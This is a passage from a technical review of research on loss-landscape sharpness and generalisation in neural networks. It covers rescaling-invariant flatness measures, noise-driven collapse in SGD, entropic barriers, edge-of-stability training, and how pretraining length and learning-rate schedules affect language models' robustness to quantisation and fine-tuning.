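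*On the Maximum Hessian Eigenvalue and Generalization* (Kaur, Cohen and Lipton, 2022) calls these rescaled networks artificial, because SGD would be unlikely to reach them. If so, sharpness might still predict generalisation among networks that people actually train. But *Muon Operates Beyond the Edge of Stability* (2026) notes that differences in scale often arise in practice, when researchers compare networks trained with different optimisers.

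### Measures that ignore rescaling

Several groups have responded with measures that rescaling doesn't affect. Adaptive sharpness, which Kwon and colleagues introduced in 2021, measures how much the loss can rise when each weight is perturbed in proportion to its size. In the two-weight model, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 10% of each weight gives the same average loss at every minimum, so the roughly fifty-fold gap that ordinary noise produced between (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) disappears.

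Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2020), in *Relative Flatness and Generalization*, measure flatness by combining curvature with the size of a layer's weights. They report a strong correlation with generalisation, and prove a link under conditions on how representative the training data are and how well the network's internal features tolerate perturbation. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) proposes another measure and also reports a strong correlation, but warns that measures unaffected by rescaling can still differ in how well they track generalisation.

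Huang and Deng favour local entropy, a measure of how many good solutions lie near a given one. The measure works for networks whose weights take only a few fixed values, because those weights can't be rescaled freely. With continuous weights, the volume of good solutions within a fixed distance still depends on how the weights are scaled.

Adaptive sharpness also does not correct for one kind of scaling. Once a classifier gets every training example right, multiplying its last-layer weights by 10 makes it more confident and lowers both its loss and its adaptive sharpness, without changing any of its decisions. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore tested adaptive sharpness with and without first bringing the outputs to a standard scale.

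### Larger tests

They tested whether sharpness correlates strongly with test error, or at least whether the flattest networks perform well. Their main measure of sharpness was the largest rise in loss possible when every weight can change by up to a small fixed proportion. They used a rank correlation that is 1 if the sharper of two networks always has the higher test error, and −1 if it always has the lower test error. If flatter networks are better, the correlation should be positive.

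| Networks | What varied | Correlation of sharpness with test error |
|---|---|---|
| 56 vision transformers, trained on ImageNet | Data augmentation, weight decay, dropout | Near zero or negative |
| 72 versions of CLIP, an image model, nearly all fine-tuned on ImageNet | Learning rate, training length and other settings | No useful link on ImageNet, negative on unusual images |
| 50 versions of BERT, a language model, fine-tuned on sentence pairs | Random seed only | At most 0.04 |
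| 200 ResNet-18 networks, trained on CIFAR-10 | Learning rate, SAM radius, augmentation, mixing of images | 0.30 or −0.36, depending on the version of the measure |
| 200 vision transformers, trained on CIFAR-10 | The same settings | No strong positive link, and −0.68 without standardised outputs |

The vision transformers trained on ImageNet had test errors from 21.8% to 37.2%, so there were large differences for sharpness to predict. The BERT models performed almost equally well on ordinary test sentences, but their errors ranged from 45% to 95% on one set of deliberately misleading sentences, and sharpness didn't predict which models would fail.

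The CIFAR-10 tests included only networks with at most 1% training error, so incomplete training can't explain the weak correlations. Among ResNets trained with the same augmentation and image mixing, flatter networks had clearly lower test errors. The pattern disappeared across the combined groups because augmentation and mixing changed the test error in ways that sharpness didn't capture. This may explain why earlier studies of small image networks found stronger links.

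### Why the right measure depends on the data

Andriushchenko and colleagues also studied a model that consists of several two-weight models side by side. Each input is multiplied by a pair of weights, and the results are added up. Suppose there are three inputs and two training examples. The inputs (3, 5, 0) should give 3, and (4, 0, 5) should give 4. Both of these solutions fit exactly:

- The products of the weight pairs are (1, 0, 0), so the network uses only the first input.
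- The products are (0, 0.6, 0.8), so it uses only the other two.

If the two weights in each pair are equal and the loss is half the mean squared error, the Hessian's trace is 25 for the first solution and 35 for the second, but its largest eigenvalue is 25 for the first and 20 for the second. The first solution is therefore flatter by trace and sharper by largest eigenvalue. Rescaling doesn't cause this disagreement, since the weights in each pair are already equal.

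For the new inputs (1, 0, 0), the first solution predicts 1 and the second predicts 0, and the training data don't show which is right. The solution that is flatter by the trace is better if the true answer depends on only one input, and the solution that is flatter by the largest eigenvalue is better if it depends on the other two.

Andriushchenko and colleagues find that in this kind of model, with suitably scaled adaptive sharpness and simplified data, the average-case measure equals the sum of the absolute products and the worst-case measure equals the largest one. A low sum suits problems where few inputs matter, while a low maximum suits problems where many do. They trained 200 such networks on a problem with 200 inputs, 90% of them irrelevant. Even the average-case measure, which suits this problem, had a rank correlation of only about 0.8 with test loss.

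### When learning rate affects both

Flatness and generalisation can improve together even if neither affects the other. In full-batch training at the edge of stability, the largest Hessian eigenvalue ends near 2/η, so it depends mostly on the learning rate, η. If a higher learning rate also improves generalisation for some other reason, flatter networks will generalise better, but not because they are flatter.

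In *The activity-weight duality in feed forward neural networks* (2022), raising the learning rate from 0.005 to 0.1 lowered both the sharpness and the gap between training and test loss, while larger minibatches raised both. This pattern fits either explanation. *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026) acknowledges the same ambiguity in its own experiments and suggests that a third factor, such as how well the network's built-in tendencies match the data, could produce both flatness and good generalisation.

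The CLIP results show that a common cause can even reverse the correlation. Low learning rates left the networks sharper but preserved more of what CLIP had learned from its much larger original dataset. That knowledge helped with unusual images such as sketches, so the sharper networks did better on them.

To separate the two, Kaur and colleagues changed one part of training at a time and measured the largest Hessian eigenvalue and the test accuracy. They trained every network to 99% training accuracy. The dropout tests used Fashion-MNIST, and the others used CIFAR-10.

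| Change to training | Largest eigenvalue | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Higher learning rate, minibatches of 100 | Falls | Rises |
| Higher learning rate, minibatches of 5,000 | Falls | Levels off |
| Higher learning rate and proportionally larger minibatches | Falls | About the same |
| Larger SAM radius, small minibatches | Falls | Rises |
| Larger SAM radius, large minibatches | Falls | No gain, sometimes a slight loss |
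| Dropout raised from 10% to 70% | Falls | Falls |
| Batch normalisation added, high learning rate | About the same | Rises |

Lowering the eigenvalue did not always improve accuracy. Among runs with similar eigenvalues, those with small minibatches were often much more accurate than those with large ones. Kaur and colleagues also cite *Flatness is a False Friend* (2020), in which a penalty on large weights led to sharper minima that generalised well.

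These tests rule out the largest eigenvalue as a general explanation, but they didn't measure the trace, which might behave differently. The SAM result also depends on the architecture. In networks with batch normalisation, a larger SAM radius improved accuracy with large minibatches too.

### Pushing networks away from flat solutions

A more direct test is to push networks away from flat solutions during training. Han, Adilova and Petzka (2025) did this in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, using relative flatness as the measure. The networks generalised late, even on tasks where that delay doesn't normally occur. Changing how tightly the internal representations of each class clustered did not cause this delay. Han and colleagues conclude that relative flatness is potentially necessary for generalisation.

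Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, questions whether this experiment changed flatness alone. As a stand-in for relative flatness, Han and colleagues used a simpler quantity proportional to the sum of the squared last-layer weights. But a classifier's probabilities depend only on the differences between its class scores. Suppose three classes have weights 1, 0 and −1 on a single feature. Adding 10 to each weight leaves every prediction unchanged but raises the sum of squares from 2 to 302. Training that rewards a high value of this quantity can therefore increase it without making the network's predictions any more sensitive.

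Opazo compared 45 pairs of networks that made the same predictions but differed by a factor of 100 in this measure. After one training step that rewarded a high value of the measure, the predictions within every pair differed. When the step used a corrected measure instead, they still matched. The factor of 100 was deliberately extreme. In five ordinary image networks, the original measure started only 10% to 12% above the corrected one.

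In longer CIFAR-10 runs, rewarding the original measure lowered test accuracy by an average of 10.6 percentage points compared with ordinary training. Accuracy recovered by 11.9 points after Opazo removed the reward and changed the optimiser settings as planned. The reward clearly harms generalisation, but not necessarily by changing flatness. Of two corrected versions, one met the test for delayed generalisation in only one of five runs and the other in only two of five, so whether flatness is necessary remains an open question.

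### Flat classifiers that overfit

Flatness isn't sufficient either, at least for classifiers. *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?* (Qiao and Wang, 2025) studies networks with a single input, one hidden ReLU layer and two classes. The training labels are random, with probabilities determined by an unknown true function of the input. It calls a solution flat if its largest Hessian eigenvalue is at most 2/η.

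Rescaling can't produce the counterexample they need. It can make a solution arbitrarily sharp, but it can't make one arbitrarily flat, just as the sharpness in the two-weight model never falls below 2. Qiao and Wang use confidence instead. For any labels on n evenly spaced inputs, even completely random ones, they construct a network that gets every label right with a score of size γ. Apart from a constant factor, its largest eigenvalue is at most

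(n²γ + 1)e^(−γ)

For n = 10, this is 0.045 at γ = 10 and 0.000004 at γ = 20. The network has memorised the noise, but it becomes flatter as its predictions become more confident. This happens because the curvature of the logistic loss vanishes for confident predictions that match the labels. With squared error, earlier work on the same kind of network found that every solution that fits noisy labels exactly must be sharp.

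Gradient descent can reach flat solutions that overfit. In one experiment, the labels of ten training points were chosen by coin flip, so there was no pattern to learn. After 100,000 steps with η = 1, the training loss and the largest eigenvalue were both approaching zero, and the network was badly overfitted.

Flatness helps where the network is uncertain, because the logistic loss curves strongly there. A limit on the Hessian therefore restricts how sharply the network's output can bend near uncertain predictions, but has little effect where all predictions are confident.

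Qiao and Wang's guarantee covers the interior of the range between the leftmost and rightmost inputs whose true labels are uncertain. An input might count as uncertain if its probability of a positive label is between 18% and 82%, for example. Besides flatness, the guarantee requires that:

- the network's outputs stay bounded
- its test loss already approaches the best possible value as the data grow, however slowly
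- it fits the labels in that range at least as well as the true function does
- the true function doesn't bend too much

The extra test loss in that range then shrinks at least as fast as n^(−2/5), up to logarithmic factors, which is close to the best possible rate. Ten times as much data cuts the bound by a factor of about 2.5, however many hidden units the network has. In a separate result that doesn't require flatness, the gap between training and test loss goes to zero if the outputs stay bounded and the overall size of the weights grows more slowly than n.

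In the main experiments, with 80 to 400 training points and 400 hidden units, high learning rates produced simple functions, while very low ones produced functions that followed the noise. Test performance was best at intermediate rates, because the highest rates made the function too simple. The theory doesn't prove that gradient descent will reach a solution that meets the conditions, and it covers only one-dimensional inputs.

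### When a drift toward flatness is progress

A drift toward flat minima can improve a network only if it changes the predictions. In the two-weight model it changes none. In the three-input example, moving from the solution with trace 35 to the one with trace 25 does change them, which helps or hurts depending on which inputs really matter.

Lower sharpness is most useful as a sign of better generalisation when comparing networks with the same architecture, data and augmentation, as with the ResNets on CIFAR-10. Even then, it may partly reflect a well-chosen learning rate. Across different training methods, or on data unlike the training set, the flatter network can easily perform worse, so researchers have to measure test performance directly.

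## Does the pull toward flat or simple regions delay better solutions?

Flatter solutions often do no better on new data, so a pull toward them could slow the search without improving the result. It could also speed up the search, because gradient descent can take larger steps where the curvature is lower. Besides favouring flat minima, minibatch noise can keep a network simpler than the task requires, which leaves the training loss higher.

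### How noise can hold a network at a saddle point

A hidden unit whose weights are all zero usually gets no gradient from any example, so SGD can't change its weights, just as it can't separate two identical units. Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023) show in *Stochastic Collapse* that gradient noise can draw a network toward such states even when the full gradient points away from them.

This can happen because the random steps get smaller as the network gets closer to the saddle. Suppose the two-weight model trains on the input 1 with η = 0.1. The label is 6 half the time and −4 the other half, so it averages 1. If both weights are equal and close to zero, a step multiplies them by 1.6 when the label is 6 and by 0.6 when it is −4. The average factor is 1.1, so gradient descent on the average label leaves the saddle. But one step of each kind multiplies the weights by 1.6 × 0.6 = 0.96, so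 after 50 steps of each kind they have shrunk to 13% of their starting size.

Even a run that starts at the solution (1, 1), where the loss on the average label is zero, ends near the origin, where that loss is 0.5. The factors at (1, 1) are 1.5 and 0.5, so each pair of steps shrinks the weights by a quarter.

The general condition follows from taking logarithms, because random factors multiply but their logarithms add. Suppose a weight θ near zero grows at an average rate μ, with random fluctuations of variance ζ² per unit of time. Since ln(1 + a) is about a − ½a² for small a, the logarithm of θ grows at the rate

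μ − ½ζ²

The weight therefore shrinks toward zero if μ is below ½ζ². Near a point that SGD can't leave, μ is minus the curvature of the loss, so the point attracts SGD if

L″(0) + ½ζ² > 0

This condition always holds at a minimum of the loss. At a saddle or a maximum, L″(0) is negative, so the condition holds only if the noise term outweighs it. The noise term grows with the learning rate and shrinks with the minibatch size. In the example, the weights collapse because their average growth per step is 0.1, while half the variance is 0.125.

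Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a single weight θ whose loss is ¼(θ² − μ)². The loss has minima at ±√μ and a maximum at zero. Away from zero, log |θ| grows at the rate μ − θ² − ½ζ². The weight can settle away from zero only if this rate averages zero, so θ² must average μ − ½ζ². With μ = 1, that average is 1 without noise and 0.5 when ζ² = 1. When ζ² reaches 2, the average would be zero, and the weight collapses onto the maximum. Their simulations show a sudden transition at this noise level.

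SGD collapses toward places where its own noise vanishes, and these need not be flat. This differs from a preference for flatness, because higher curvature makes a point more attractive in the condition above.

Ramachandran and Sra (2026), in *Percolation Dynamics in Optimization*, find that noise alone can't hold a network in such a state if the noise is equally strong in two or more independent directions leading away from it, since random sideways steps add to the distance. The inward pull must then come from the slope of the loss or from weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. In their experiments with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, weight decay helped drive parts of the network to merge. They also argue that these mergers happen in sudden blocks rather than smoothly.

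### Collapse in image networks

To test for collapse in larger networks, Chen and colleagues trained VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. They counted units as identical if their weights differed by no more than about 10% of their size. After training, many layers contained large groups of nearly identical units. Higher learning rates usually left fewer distinct units, as the theory predicts. The simple condition predicts that smaller minibatches strengthen the collapse, but changing the minibatch size had more complicated effects.

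They then studied the effect of lowering the learning rate in a linear network, where training splits into independent parts as described earlier. The parts with a weak signal collapse while the learning rate is high. They can grow again after it drops, but the longer it stayed high, the closer to zero they start.

The two-weight example shows how large this delay can be. Cutting the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.01 changes the factors near zero from 1.6 and 0.6 to 1.06 and 0.96. Their product is then 1.018, so the weights grow again. But each extra 1,000 steps at the high rate typically delays the later escape from zero by about 2,300 steps.

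This delays progress on training loss, but it can improve performance on new data, because the weakest signals in a training set are often noise. Chen and colleagues trained VGG-16 and a ResNet at a learning rate of 0.1, then cut the rate to 0.01. Training loss and test accuracy had both levelled off after 10,000 steps at the higher rate, but the later the cut came, the higher the final test accuracy and the fewer distinct units the networks had. The experiment doesn't show that losing units caused the improvement, because a long phase at a high learning rate also changes other things, including sharpness.

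Any benefit of collapse may depend on training repeatedly on the same data. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) describes the Golden Path hypothesis, which applies when every minibatch is new. Under this hypothesis, gradient descent without noise always has a loss on new data at least as low as SGD's when both start from the same weights. If this is right, noise can only slow learning in that setting.

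### Nearly identical units that fail to separate

*Rare Gate Disagreements Can Limit Plasticity* gives a more direct example of a delay. In it, a network with two ReLU units learns two tasks in a row. The first task needs only one direction in the input, so both units turn toward it. The second task requires them to separate again.

Each ReLU is active for half of all inputs. If the directions of two units differ by an angle δ, only one unit is active on a fraction δ/π of inputs. Only these inputs push the units apart. Both units receive the same random linear update on all other inputs, and weight decay brings them closer together.

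The full gradient averages over all inputs, including the rare useful ones, but a minibatch usually contains none of these. Suppose the angle starts at 0.00001 radians, with minibatches of 16, η = 0.001 and a weight decay of 0.05. The angle keeps shrinking until a useful input is drawn, so the expected number of them in all future minibatches is only about one. If the angle starts ten times smaller, the chance of ever drawing one is about 10%.

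In one simulation, after 400,000 steps on the first task, noiseless descent separated the units roughly 34,000 steps into the second. Four SGD runs from the same weights never drew a useful example, and their error stayed close to that of a single unit. The paper proves that such failures can last for a time that grows exponentially as the learning rate shrinks. The proof covers only about 1% of random starting weights and requires a long enough first task. After a first task of any fixed length, SGD with a small enough learning rate recovers.

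The first task and weight decay bring the units together here, not the flatness of the region. The kind of noise also matters. Added random noise can separate the units because it changes each one differently. In fully connected networks with exact duplicates, *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* reports that a single step with added noise at 1% of the gradient's size was enough to start separating the units. Vision transformers also escaped, but did not move far.

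### Barriers without a rise in loss

Noise can also stop a network from moving between solutions connected by a low-loss path. In *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025) trained image networks on CIFAR-10 from different random starts, then searched for curved, low-loss paths between pairs of solutions. The loss along these paths was often lower than at the two ends, but its curvature rose sharply in between, as measured by both the trace and the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian.

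Rising curvature produces a push back toward the ends, for the same reason that noise favours wide stretches in the valley model by Yang, Tang and Tu. If noise of strength T is equal in every direction and g is the curvature across the path, the run behaves as if the loss contained an extra term, ½T ln g, even if the path itself is level. (The paper's version is twice as large, because it leaves out a factor of ½ when differentiating the loss.)

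A single steep direction only modestly reduces the time a run spends in a stretch of the path, but a large network can have many steep directions, and their effects multiply. If the curvature doubles in 20 directions, the share of time spent there falls by a factor of 2¹⁰, or about 1,000. Di Carlo and colleagues found that all of the Hessian spectrum they measured shifted upward in the middle of a path. They call this an entropic barrier. A run can cross it, but random steps are very unlikely to carry it across.

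To observe the push directly, they started networks partway along a path and trained them with SGD, moving the weights back to the nearest point on the path every 15 steps. The networks drifted back toward the nearest end, even where this raised the loss. They returned faster with smaller minibatches or higher learning rates, and also when trained with Adam or SGD with momentum instead of plain SGD.

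A second experiment compared copies of a network that shared the first part of their training, then separated and saw the data in different orders. When the copies separated early, the loss rose between their final solutions. Separating them later mostly removed this loss barrier, but curvature still rose between them. Curvature may therefore matter more in the later stages of reaching a solution.

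Because the loss was lower in the middle of the paths, this is good evidence that noise can draw training away from a lower training loss. It doesn't show that a network there would do better on new data. Di Carlo and colleagues suggest the barriers might even protect good solutions by keeping training away from overfitted ones, but they didn't test this. Without the regular corrections, SGD also left the path. A barrier on one path doesn't rule out an easier route elsewhere, and they note that their search methods may favour certain kinds of path.

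### When a run settles in one valley

When a run commits to a region also affects which solution it finds. In *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, a follow-up to the valley model, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured this for small networks trained on MNIST. At different points in an SGD run, they switched to full-batch gradient descent, which took the network to the bottom of whichever valley it was in. They counted two of the resulting solutions as similar if both misclassified nearly the same test images.

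Early switches led to different solutions, which were flatter and had lower test loss the longer SGD ran before the switch. After a certain point, called the freezing time, all later switches led to similar solutions. In most settings, the freezing time came no later than when the network first classified every training image correctly.

They repeated the experiment with learning rates from 0.002 to 0.1 and minibatches of 10 to 500, running each setting 20 times. Stronger noise delayed freezing and led to flatter solutions on average. Test accuracy differed little between settings, though the best of the 20 runs tended to be better with stronger noise.

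Their mathematical model has two equally deep valleys, one wider than the other, that become harder to move between as training continues. At any fixed point in training, stronger noise weakens the preference for the wide valley because it makes both valleys easy to leave. But it also keeps the run moving between them until later in training, when the wide valley's advantage is greater. This second effect is larger, so stronger noise makes the run more likely to end in the wide valley. By their approximation, if the wide valley has a third of the narrow one's curvature, doubling the noise doubles the odds of ending in the wide one.

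A later freezing time does not necessarily mean slower training, because Yang and colleagues measure it as the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate, η. If this product doubles when the learning rate rises tenfold, the network freezes in a fifth as many steps. Smaller minibatches also reduce the computation per step.

Some of the measured flatness came from rescaling between layers, but this affected all the continuations similarly, so it doesn't explain why later switches gave flatter solutions. It is less certain that the solutions lie in separate valleys. The group found loss barriers on direct paths between solutions, but curved paths might avoid them, as they did in the networks that Di Carlo and colleagues studied.

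### What the sharpness ceiling costs

The limit on sharpness (the largest Hessian eigenvalue, S) can slow even full-batch training, which has no minibatch noise. When sharpness reaches the limit of 2/η, oscillations cancel the part of each step that would raise it further, which is the self-stabilisation described earlier. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) averages out these oscillations to get a smooth path, the central flow, which makes it easy to calculate how much the limit slows training.

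Without the limit, small steps would lower the loss at a rate of η|∇L|² per step. Let cos be the cosine of the angle between the downhill direction −∇L and the direction in which sharpness rises fastest, ∇S. The part of the gradient along ∇S has length |∇L| · cos, and the central flow removes it. By Pythagoras, the squared length of what remains is |∇L|²(1 − cos²), so the loss falls at the rate

η|∇L|²(1 − cos²)

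If cos is 0.6, progress per unit of time falls to 64% of what it would be without the limit. If the two directions are at right angles, the limit doesn't slow progress. The formula applies when one eigenvalue is at the limit and ordinary descent would raise it. If descent would lower the sharpness, the flow removes nothing and the sharpness falls below the limit.

However, a run without the limit can't keep taking the same steps. If it entered a region ten times as sharp, it would need steps about a tenth the size to stay stable, and would make 10% of the progress per step if the gradient were equally long. The restrained run makes 64%, so it is 6.4 times as fast. In this comparison, the restrained run would be slower only if cos were above about 0.95.

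This fits the earlier VGG-19 result, where training at the edge of stability was far faster than avoiding it would have been. Cohen and colleagues also report that higher learning rates usually speed up full-batch training, as long as it doesn't diverge. So the speed gained from larger steps usually outweighs the speed lost to the restricted path.

The measured training loss slightly overstates the harm done by oscillation. At sharpness 2/η, an oscillation with an average squared distance of σ² from the valley floor adds σ²/η to the average loss. Most of this extra loss disappears when the learning rate drops and the oscillation dies down. The loss along the central flow never rises, even when the measured loss fluctuates.

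Cohen and colleagues derived the central flow informally, then compared it with real training in small versions of six architectures, including a transformer and a ResNet. The flow closely matched the long-term path of training, but it was less accurate at very high learning rates and often when the loss was cross-entropy. Minibatch training would need a further theory.

### Optimisers that gain speed by staying flat

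With plain gradient descent, someone has to choose a higher learning rate to benefit from low sharpness. Some adaptive optimisers raise it automatically. A simplified version of RMSProp divides the learning rate η by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. When a run starts to oscillate, the gradients grow, so the steps shrink. Cohen and colleagues show that at the edge of stability the actual step size averages 2/S, the largest stable value at the current point.

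In this regime, changing η therefore changes how strongly the oscillations push toward lower sharpness, but doesn't directly change the step size. For example, in the version without a running average, every step has length η. Near the edge, the run jumps back and forth across the valley and stays about η/2 from the floor on each side. The push toward lower sharpness is proportional to the average squared distance from the floor, which is about η²/4.

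Cohen and colleagues tested how this push affects speed by comparing smooth versions of the optimiser with and without it. Both started at the same point and always used the step size 2/S. At first, the version with the push lowered the loss more slowly, because part of its movement went into reducing sharpness. Later it overtook the other version, which had entered sharper regions and had to take smaller steps. In the same comparison, a higher η slowed progress at first and sped it up later.

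This experiment trained a Mamba network, a type of sequence model, to sort numbers. A ResNet trained on part of CIFAR-10 gave a similar result with full RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum and sets a separate step size for each weight. Removing RMSProp's push toward lower curvature led to sharper regions, smaller steps and slower training.

This is the clearest evidence that a pull toward flat regions can speed up the search, because the comparison changes only the pull. It covers full-batch training and training loss, so it doesn't show whether the faster run also performs better on new data.

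### How gradient training differs from evolution

The effect of robustness on speed differs from evolution for several reasons.

| | Large evolving population | SGD |
|---|---|---|
| What changes at random | The genotypes of individual offspring | One set of weights, usually most strongly in steep directions |
| What happens after a harmful change | The affected lineage tends to die out, and others replace it | Training continues from the changed weights, and later gradients usually correct them |
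| What guides the search | The fitness of variants that have already appeared | The slope of the loss, even before a better solution appears |

In an evolving population, a better variant doesn't affect the search until some individual carries it, but gradient descent doesn't need to find a better solution by chance if the loss slopes toward it. Even a slight slope sets the direction, though a small gradient makes movement slow, as it does near a saddle point.

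This advantage disappears when there is no slope to follow. The full gradient is zero along a manifold of minima, and a better solution behind a loss barrier doesn't change the gradient on the near side. Movement then depends on noise, as it does for a population on a neutral network. Entropic barriers are even harder to cross, because noise can push the network back even when the loss falls toward the middle of the path.

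A population also keeps some members with fragile genotypes. In the three-position example, 63% of a large population still carries one of the three fragile genotypes after the drift has finished, and their offspring can keep finding variants that the most robust genotype can't reach. A single SGD run has only one set of weights at a time, so a pull toward flat or simple regions moves the entire search.

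On the other hand, SGD doesn't have to discard failed attempts. Sideways steps that briefly raise the loss can add up to steady movement toward lower sharpness, which allows larger steps later.

### Robust solutions and nearby solutions

Being robust is different from being close to a better solution. The forum post *The Red Queen’s Race in Weight Space* likens the many equivalent weight settings around a network's solution to mutational robustness. It distinguishes this from evolvability, which it describes as being a small change away from a good solution when the data change.

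The two-weight model separates the two properties. Suppose the correct output changes from 1 to 2, so the product of the weights should now be 2. The nearest new solution to the flat minimum (1, 1) is (1.41, 1.41), which is 0.59 away. The sharp minimum (10, 0.1) has a new solution about 0.1 away, near (10, 0.2). The sharp minimum is closer because a small change in the weights there has a large effect on the output.

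With a learning rate of η = 0.01, gradient descent from the sharp minimum reaches a product of about 2 in one step. From the flat minimum, it needs about 115 steps to get within 1% of 2. With η = 0.1, it needs 10 steps from the flat minimum and diverges from the sharp one. Robustness therefore delays adaptation at the low learning rate but makes the higher one usable.

So we also can't use a network's robustness to predict how fast it will learn a new task, because the useful change may lie in a direction where the output is sensitive or in one where it isn't.

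### A control like Bullock's

Bullock's plateau crawler kept the mutations but removed selection for robustness, which let him measure the effect of that selection. An equivalent test for SGD would keep the minibatch noise and the descent on the loss, but cancel the average push that the noise creates toward flat regions. Ordinary SGD and the modified version would start from the same weights, and the test would record how long each takes to reach a given training loss and a given accuracy on new data.

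The comparison by Cohen and colleagues comes close to isolating the effect of the pull toward flat regions for full-batch adaptive optimisers, since it keeps the descent and the step-size rule but removes the push toward low curvature. It is unclear whether anyone has run the full equivalent with minibatch noise. Comparing small and large minibatches can't replace that experiment, because minibatch size changes the pull toward flat regions, the amount of random exploration and the computation per step all at once.

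## Do large language models become more or less robust as they train?

Most of the networks discussed so far were image classifiers or models with only a few weights. Language models are far larger, and training rarely brings their loss close to zero, because even a perfect model often couldn't be certain of the next word. So a language model's sharpness can't vanish just because the model becomes confident about every example, as a classifier's can.

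Developers also change a language model's weights after pretraining, the main training run. They fine-tune the model on new tasks and quantise it, rounding each weight so that it takes up fewer bits. Random noise, quantisation and fine-tuning test robustness in different ways.

Suppose quantisation rounds every weight to the nearest of several levels a distance Δ apart. The rounding errors then spread evenly between −Δ/2 and Δ/2, with a variance of Δ²/12. If they behave like random noise, the formula for parameter robustness gives an average rise in loss of about

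(Δ²/24) · trace(H)

Four bits allow 16 levels and three bits allow only 8. Over the same range, losing that bit more than doubles the spacing between levels and so more than quadruples the damage. This is only a rough estimate, because modern methods choose the rounding to change each layer's output as little as possible.

Fine-tuning moves the weights in one direction, so the damage to the model's earlier abilities depends on the curvature along that direction. A low Hessian trace therefore doesn't guarantee that the damage will be small.

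### Longer training and greater damage

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, studied OLMo-1B, an open model with one billion parameters. Its developers published copies saved throughout pretraining on 3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Before fine-tuning, the model kept improving until the end of pretraining. But when the saved versions were fine-tuned to follow instructions, the final version scored up to 3% lower on an instruction-following test than the version saved at 2.3 trillion tokens, and 2% lower on a set of science questions. The final version did about as well as the one saved at 1.5 trillion tokens.

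Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining. They did not find it in OLMo-7B at up to 3 trillion training tokens, but that is only about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with 3,000 for the smaller model.

The saved copies came from a run with a falling learning rate, so the later ones had trained on more data but also had a lower learning rate. To remove the difference in learning rate, the team trained models of 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens and lowered the learning rate to zero in every run. They then added Gaussian noise of the same size to each model. The noise raised perplexity, the exponential of the loss, more in models trained on more tokens. If anything, perplexity understates this trend, because models trained on more tokens have a lower loss, where the same rise in loss adds less to perplexity. A rise of 0.1 in the loss adds 5.7 to the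 perplexity when the loss is 4, but only 3.5 when it is 3.5.

At first, the model improved faster than its sensitivity grew, so longer training gave a better model even after noise was added. Later, the growing sensitivity outweighed the improvement, and this happened earlier with larger noise. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate gave the same pattern. Choosing the best learning rate for each new task helped, but for four of six tasks, enough extra pretraining still made the fine-tuned model worse on the kind of text it was pretrained on.

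Springer and colleagues explain the pattern with a two-layer linear network, which learns the strongest relationships in the data first. Suppose each layer is a d × d matrix and noise of variance γ² hits every weight. Learning a relationship of strength s lowers the loss by s², but it also requires nonzero weights, and noise in the other layer then passes through them. The expected loss after noise changes by

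2dγ²s − s²

With d = 100 and γ = 0.05, learning a relationship is worthwhile only if its strength s is above 0.5. Learning one of strength 0.2 lowers the original loss by 0.04 but adds 0.10 to the damage from noise.

Fine-tuning can also distort what pretraining has learned. Suppose the right strength for a relationship is 0.2 on the original data and 0.5 on the new task. In this model, if pretraining hasn't learned the relationship, its strength stays at zero during fine-tuning, which adds 0.04 to the loss on the original data. If pretraining has learned it, fine-tuning moves its strength to 0.5, which adds 0.09.

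Sensitivity grows in this model because the network has learned more, not because training prefers sharp solutions. Training from small weights keeps the two layers balanced, and no other weights that compute the same function would be less sensitive to the noise. A real language model may also be more sensitive than its task requires.

### More data or a lower learning rate?

Kumar et al. (2024) and Ouyang et al. (2024) reported that quantisation does more damage to models trained on more data for their size. In *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025) argue that the learning rate, rather than the amount of data, mainly explains this result.

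They quantised hundreds of saved copies from six open-source training efforts, with models of up to 32 billion parameters and runs of up to 15 trillion tokens. One of these models, SmolLM3, has 3 billion parameters and used a warmup-stable-decay schedule, in which the learning rate rises briefly, stays constant for most of the run and then falls quickly. Quantisation raised its loss by a percentage that grew at the start of training, then stayed roughly level for some ten trillion tokens. That percentage rose sharply when the learning rate fell, while the unquantised model's loss improved.

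Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues then trained a model with 160 million parameters and lowered its learning rate at different points between 12 and 100 billion tokens. Quantisation did similar damage to all the resulting models. They also repeated Kumar and colleagues' experiment. With the original cosine schedule, which lowers the learning rate gradually throughout training, the damage grew with the amount of training data. With warmup-stable-decay, it grew more slowly in a 70-million-parameter model and not at all in the 160-million-parameter one.

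In another comparison, two models reached a similar loss, but the one trained with three times the peak learning rate degraded less when quantised. Since the two were about equally good before quantisation, the other model's greater fragility can't come from having learned more.

However, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, again found that quantisation did much more damage to models trained on more data. They trained 60-million-parameter models on 12 to 192 billion tokens, and the damage from Gaussian noise also grew with the number of tokens. Even with a warmup-stable-decay schedule, the models were most sensitive to quantisation after the longest runs.

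These results are easier to reconcile if the time spent at low learning rates matters. With a cosine schedule, a run 16 times as long also spends 16 times as many steps at low rates. The same is true of warmup-stable-decay if the decay always takes up 10% of the run. In a run of 192 billion tokens, the decay then lasts 19.2 billion tokens, which is longer than the entire shortest run. The experiments by Springer and colleagues have this problem too, because lowering the learning rate to zero in every run equalizes the final rate but not the time spent near it.

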